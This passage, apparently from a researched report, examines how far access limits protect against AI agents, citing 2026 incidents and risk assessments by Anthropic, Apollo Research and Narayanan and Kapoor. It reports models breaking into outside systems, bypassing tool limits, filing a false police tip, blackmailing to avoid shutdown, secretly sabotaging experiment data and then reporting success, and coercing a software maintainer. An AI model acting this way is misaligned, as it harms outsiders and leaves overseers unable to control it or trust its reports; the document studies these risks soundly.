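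Both the institute and Anthropic found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice they are being tested. If it is because they notice, their better behavior in tests is weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

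On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed other cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than in the four break-ins.

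Anthropic asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page for tips about an unsolved murder. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police system marked the tip, dated 18 July, as spam and that nobody investigated it. The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

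Haiku 4.5 had instructions not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but nobody had thought to prohibit submitting forms in general. A tool that could read pages but not submit anything would have prevented the false tip without anyone having to foresee it, though it would also have ruled out many of the tasks Anthropic wanted to try.

Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This removes the access instead of relying on better instructions, but it doesn't cover Anthropic's everyday internal use, where some of the cases occurred (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

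### Whether isolation is enough

Anthropic believes that the four break-ins would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* likewise concluded that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". On this reading, access was the decisive limit, because models with the same faults but no connection could have attacked only fictional companies.

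In at least one exercise, the test models had been connected to the internet since January 2026, and for about half a year nobody knew. Anyone asked that spring whether the models could harm outsiders would probably have answered that they had no internet access. That answer was wrong even though it came from a leading AI company working with a specialist security firm.

The first reading is right about the cause, and isolation remains a very good remedy. But the second reading matters more to the claim that human-granted access limits harm, because that claim has to hold before an accident. Believing that an environment is closed gives little protection if nobody has verified it, and the error was not rare. When Anthropic later checked its recent internal evaluations, it found various other configuration errors that models had used, although none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

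Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence. The company had spent the spring strengthening its own security, and had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But it had overlooked evaluations, especially those that other companies ran.

Its new rules for partners address the second reading. Exercises should run without internet access by default, and partners should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision, and check that the task has a solution. Prompts should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of describing the environment, because a description may be false.

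Anthropic has also added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape and alerts a person. In its tests of safeguards it already had, the classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5 against hacking would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and Claude Code's auto mode would have stopped two of them.

Even careful checks can miss a flaw that nobody has discovered, and OpenAI's models escaped through one. Some tests also need the internet to be realistic, and most useful agents need it for their work. People have to limit which sites, accounts and actions those agents can use, and verifying a long list of such limits is much harder than checking that a machine has no connection.

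## Three assessments of how much limited access protects

Three documents from 2025 assessed how far limits on access protect people, before the 2026 break-ins came to light. Two computer scientists argued that organisations would generally keep control of what AI systems can do. Anthropic's assessment of one of its own models relied heavily on the model's good behaviour and limited skill. Apollo Research recommended tight limits on access but expected economic pressure to loosen them.

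### Capability without power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They reject the view of AI as a separate and possibly superintelligent species.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about control depends on separating capability from power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. Those who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that very capable systems will become powerful and that people will then lose control of them, so they concentrate on giving the systems good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit access, to keep capable systems from gaining that much power, than depend on a model's disposition.

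They expect organisations to do this mostly out of self-interest, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, leads the industry, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

They also expect organisations to extend trust gradually, giving a system access to consequential decisions only after it has performed reliably where less is at stake. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible tries to steal them, its owners will shut it down and redesign it, so it will never get to run anything important.

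They recommend familiar safeguards, including least privilege, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, regular audits, and designs that make actions reversible. They give little weight to having a person approve every action, because either the person approves actions without checking them or the business loses out to a competitor that skips the step. They also doubt that training a model can prevent misuse, since a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for marketing or phishing.

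These safeguards limit what each system can reach, not who may have a powerful model. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* takes a similar position, objecting that restricting what AI companies release burdens the makers of useful tools instead of the people who misuse them.

### How gradual trust has worked in practice

Narayanan and Kapoor call their position a worldview, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they discuss the criticism that it is almost tautological. No single incident could refute the worldview, but their claims about how organisations control AI are specific enough to compare with later events.

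The prediction about rubber stamps has held up very well. In Anthropic's experiment, most of the professional testers approved a dangerous command. The hackers of 2025 also got past Claude's training to refuse. Most of the businesses that Pan and colleagues surveyed limited their agents to a few steps at a time, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

Gradual trust has done worse. It depends on somebody reviewing a system's record before deciding whether to widen its access. Nobody made such a decision about the overly broad token at PocketOS. Developers who install a browser tool or a shell also grant most of the access at once, even when the agent has little track record.

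Early tests can do harm too. A robot that steals paperclips during a trial takes them from a real store. Anthropic's models broke into the four organisations during the kind of early testing that is supposed to catch bad behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 took over an outsider's machine in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find out until August, so the failure didn't lead to an immediate redesign.

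Market pressure produced fixes at Replit and Railway, but only after their customers' data had disappeared. It works less well when the harm falls on outsiders. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this and contrast transport with social media. After a car crash, people can usually trace the fault and blame the manufacturer. With social media, researchers still disagree about which harms the product caused, and companies have had less reason to be careful. A deleted database is more like the car crash, while an intrusion that the victim never notices is more like the social media case.

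Their analysis excludes military AI, and they accept that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss.

They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 only because their measurements were uncertain, and more observations settled the question. The 2026 incidents are observations of this kind. They weaken the argument that organisations will spot and correct a badly behaved system while the stakes are low, though they don't show that AI will cause a catastrophe.

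*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, makes the broader objection that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this doesn't make AI like earlier technologies. Similarly, a few years in which organisations widened access cautiously would not show that they will go on doing so.

### Anthropic's case for a very low risk

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would contribute to a later catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. They focused on Claude Opus 4 and judged the risk very low but not negligible. They excluded harm in which people's bad intentions play a central role, so the hacking campaigns of 2025 are not evidence for or against their conclusion.

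The full report, by Anthropic (2025), rests on three general claims. Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes. It couldn't reliably hide what it was doing during such tasks. And it probably had no dangerous goals that persisted across conversations, although it might still behave badly in rare situations.

Anthropic then considered nine routes to catastrophe and rated how much each mitigating factor reduced the risk. Four of them show how the balance varied:

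| Route | Disposition | Limits to ability | Setting and access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doing safety research badly on purpose, many times | Strong | Weak | Moderate: people took part in all critical work |
| Leaking Anthropic's secrets | Moderate | Weak | Weak: many employees, and agents working for them, had broad access |
| Copying itself to an outside server and running there | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate: Anthropic restricted how much data could leave its data centres |
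| Influencing major government decisions | Strong | Not rated | Strong: Anthropic expected governments to give it limited access |

Disposition was the only factor that Anthropic rated at least moderate for all nine routes. Limits on access mattered a lot for some routes and very little for others.

The model's limited ability mattered more than these ratings suggest, because Anthropic also used it to justify its confidence in the model's disposition. To seem harmless, a model with harmful aims would have to hide them through hundreds of tests, and Opus 4 seemed far too clumsy for that. In one test, researchers gave it an ordinary task and a harmful side task to complete in secret, and it couldn't avoid mentioning the side task when it reasoned in writing. But confidence in a model's limited ability and confidence in its disposition can weaken together, because good behaviour in tests becomes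 less convincing as a model becomes more skilful.

The strongest rating for access, in the last row, depended on Anthropic's assumption that governments are slow to adopt new technology and would not let Claude shape what officials read on a large scale. Anthropic had little control over either. It also noted that customers who build on its models "can connect Claude to whatever powerful affordances they like" and may not tell the company or the model what those connections can do.

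Inside Anthropic, limited access protected least against leaks. A single leak could do damage without much skill or planning, and staff used Claude with broad access to internal information. Claude Code asked users to approve unfamiliar commands by default, but Anthropic didn't apply such precautions consistently enough to rely on them. The company considered leaks the least well-controlled of the nine routes, though it expected them to contribute much less to a catastrophe than the others.

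The argument could be relied on only for a short time. Anthropic listed developments that would call it into question, including an improvement in reasoning equal to about three months of progress at the pace of early 2025. Before the report came out, the company had already released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the report didn't cover and which were better at recognising when they were being tested.

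### Which supports had changed by August 2026

Anthropic kept revising its case as its models improved. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, still lists the model's limited reliability on complex tasks among the reasons to trust Anthropic's tests. The *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. In June, Anthropic still rated the alignment risk "very low" in its documentation for Mythos 5.

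In its latest full risk report, from August 2026, Anthropic raised the rating to "low", citing "increased uncertainty" after the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also links the higher rating to those incidents.

The claim about ability has become much narrower. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic now argues that its models probably lack strong *covert* abilities, such as reasoning without writing it down or disguising their actions. The main claims he lists do not include that the models are unreliable at long tasks, which would be hard to defend after models worked on hacking exercises for 10 to 34 hours. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from ai.rud.is, notes that the models have also outgrown Anthropic's best tests of automated research, so those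 tests can no longer measure the limits of their skills.

Mowshowitz thinks the claim about covert abilities is probably true for now. He objects that the evidence comes from evaluations, where a model with strong covert abilities might hide them. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

Anthropic now distinguishes severe misalignment that would appear in many situations from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It considers the first very unlikely and, with less confidence, expects little harm from the second. The distinction doesn't reassure Mowshowitz, because the second kind could appear when the model is sure it isn't in a test or has a lot to gain. In that case, a model might behave well until somebody gave it access worth misusing, and its record with narrow access would be little evidence of how it would use broad access.

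The incidents also undermined Anthropic's assumptions about the setting its models operate in, because the company had been wrong about what they could reach. The August report discloses another lapse, in which unrestricted agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources.

It also describes an internal model, "Model 2", which Anthropic doesn't plan to release. On a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Keeping Model 2 private prevents outsiders from misusing it. But employees will still use it, and in 2025 Anthropic had expected models to get the most powerful access first in its own offices.

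The "low" rating doesn't cover every kind of harm. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) stresses that the report's three categories of catastrophic risk are not exhaustive. Hacking has no chapter, even though ai.rud.is calls it the biggest reason for the changes in the report. Mowshowitz says the misalignment category covers only intentional harm, not honest mistakes. An accident like the one at PocketOS would probably fall outside it, however much damage it did. The new list of routes to catastrophe also omits leaks, perhaps because Anthropic had never expected them to contribute much.

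### Blackmail in a simulated office

In a 2025 simulation, Anthropic gave Opus 4 access to email at a fictional company, where it learned that somebody planned to shut it down and found information it could use against that person. In some runs, it threatened to reveal the information unless the person dropped the plan. This flaw in Opus 4's disposition is well known, and Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that models from across the industry did similar things in such simulations.

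The simulation shows that fairly ordinary access can be enough for serious harm. The model could read and send messages, as many office assistants can, but it had no administrator's password. Least privilege would not have helped much, because the same tool that sends reminders can send threats. Once an agent has such access for a good reason, preventing harm depends mostly on the agent's disposition.

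Anthropic's blackmail scenario doesn't show how often models would blackmail people in real offices. Anthropic built it so that the model had no ethical way to protect itself, and prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences for its goals. In some extreme scenarios models did harmful things in tens of percent of runs, but Anthropic found such behaviour rare and hard to produce outside them. Opus 4 made almost no attempt to hide what it was doing.

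Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but Lynch and colleagues looked for other failures in newer models and found them. In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent in an AI lab and objected to an experiment. The project lead restricted its permission to post in a discussion channel. But the agent could still write files on the lab's system, and it used that access to replace the experiment's key data with zeros. It then reported a successful run, and admitted what it had done only when the lead asked detailed questions.

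Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. One other model did so once in 20 runs, and the other ten never did in 200 runs. These figures aren't a fair ranking of the models, because the researchers developed the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini. Gemini also said in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

At least one similar case has occurred outside a laboratory. An agent running on OpenClaw submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him to reverse his decision. We can't estimate how often this happens from one incident, but it shows that an agent can try to coerce a real person using only the ability to publish text.

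### Apollo Research's advice

In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (November 2025), Stix and colleagues try to define loss of control more precisely. They classify events by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. Fowler's eggs and the deleted Replit database count only as "deviation", limited harm that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can eventually stop, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and includes human extinction.

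Their advice focuses on an AI system's surroundings. Researchers don't agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or at what level they become dangerous, but an organisation can restrict a system's access before those questions are settled.

Stix and colleagues recommend first considering the deployment context, meaning where a system works and what it does there. A system that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps select targets. The stakes are highest where a failure could be severe and spread before anyone has time to respond, such as in critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research. Stix and colleagues would rule out some uses altogether, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

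For each affordance, the organisation should ask whether the task requires it and what else it would make possible. It should keep permissions to the minimum and review these decisions regularly. This would have helped at Replit, where the agent didn't need to change live data. The advice is much harder to follow with a shell or a browser, because nobody can list everything they make possible. It also doesn't address access that nobody knows exists, as in Anthropic's exercises.

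Stix and colleagues expect the advice to become less effective for two reasons. Limits make a system less useful, so companies and governments will be under pressure to relax them as the benefits grow. More advanced systems may also persuade people to give them more access, or find ways around the limits on their own.

### The state of vulnerability

They argue that society will therefore probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a highly capable system has or could obtain enough access to cause a loss of control, and only a catalyst is missing. That catalyst could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not be enough to prevent a loss of control.

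The argument needs five premises, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Premise | Support so far |
| --- | --- |
| AI systems keep becoming more capable | Strong. The best score on OSWorld more than doubled between January 2025 and August 2026 |
| Economic and strategic pressure widens their access | Strong for browsers, shells and public tools, but this doesn't settle what will happen in power grids or armies |
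| Some system eventually has, or can get, enough access to cause a disaster | Mostly assumed. Mythos 5 worked its way from a package registry into one company's database, which is a very long way from a national emergency |
| Misalignment or a malfunction then occurs | Partial. Small failures are common, and nobody can rule out a large one |
| Safeguards fail to contain it | Assumed. In the incidents of 2025 and 2026, the damage mostly stayed limited |

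Stix and colleagues present this as a theoretical model and don't estimate any probabilities. They conclude that most paths through a state of vulnerability eventually lead to a loss of control. How dangerous that is over time depends largely on whether the yearly risk persists or shrinks. If the chance of disaster stayed at 1% a year, it would add up to about 63% over a century. But if better safeguards halved that chance every year, the total would never reach 2%.

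They don't treat disaster as inevitable. They recommend holding the state of vulnerability "in a condition of perennial suspension" through emergency plans, testing before deployment, and controls that limit what a system can do. They hope these measures will make the fifth premise false. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the first premise, so the main challenge to their view comes from the second premise.

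### Will organisations keep access narrow?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect commercial interest and regulation to keep people in control, while Apollo Research expects commercial interest to widen AI agents' access. In 2025, Anthropic counted on governments to show restraint but expected to give its own models powerful access early.

Both predictions about commercial interest can be partly right. The businesses in Pan and colleagues' survey had restricted their agents mainly because the agents were unreliable. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's theory that access follows proven performance. But the theory also implies that businesses will widen access as performance improves, which is what Apollo Research fears. Their main disagreement is over whether good performance on everyday work is a sound reason to give a system more access. It may not be if dangerous behaviour appears only in unusual situations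 or when the system has more to gain.

Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Apollo Research about persuasion. They predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, while Apollo Research's second worry depends partly on AI becoming very persuasive. But none of the accidents so far needed a persuasive model, because people widened access for convenience or without realising it.

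### Will models keep to the access they have?

Narayanan and Kapoor want systems that remain safe even if the model misbehaves, and Apollo Research's advice has the same purpose. Anthropic's 2025 assessment depended much more on the model behaving well.

Access sets the most harm an agent can do, ability determines how much of that harm it can cause, and disposition affects how often it tries. Agents' lack of ability still protected people a good deal in early 2025, but of the three protections, it has weakened the most. People now have to rely more on limited access and on the agent's disposition, but an agent with a shell or a browser already has broad access.

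The evidence on disposition is mixed. Agents went beyond their intended access at PocketOS and in Anthropic's exercises, but in later coding tests Claude Mythos 5.1 stayed within its sandbox's limits far better than Mythos 5 had. Developers can evidently make a model more likely to stay within limits, but they can't yet show that the improvement will last in untested situations, so widening access based on that improvement alone would be unwise.

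### Will a warning come in time?

Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism depends on failures appearing early, while the stakes are low. Anthropic made a similar assumption in 2025, when it argued that "just a handful" of clear sabotage attempts would be enough to make it restrict a model. Stix and colleagues are less confident. They describe loss of control as a potentially "creeping problem", in which people may not be able to tell when they lost control. They do accept that small incidents can serve as warnings.

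So far, small failures have come first, and Replit, Railway and Anthropic all changed their systems in response, which is good evidence for the optimistic view. But a failure only works as a warning if someone notices it, and the evidence of Anthropic's sat unread in a log until OpenAI disclosed a similar break-in.

Small failures are also most useful as warnings about similar situations. A company that loses a test database learns to protect its databases, but it learns much less about the risks of an agent in a hospital or a power grid, where the first serious mistake may be irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend reversible actions, which are valuable in those settings because they leave time to respond to unexpected failures. But leaking a secret or injuring a patient can't be undone, so limits on access have to prevent those harms the first time.
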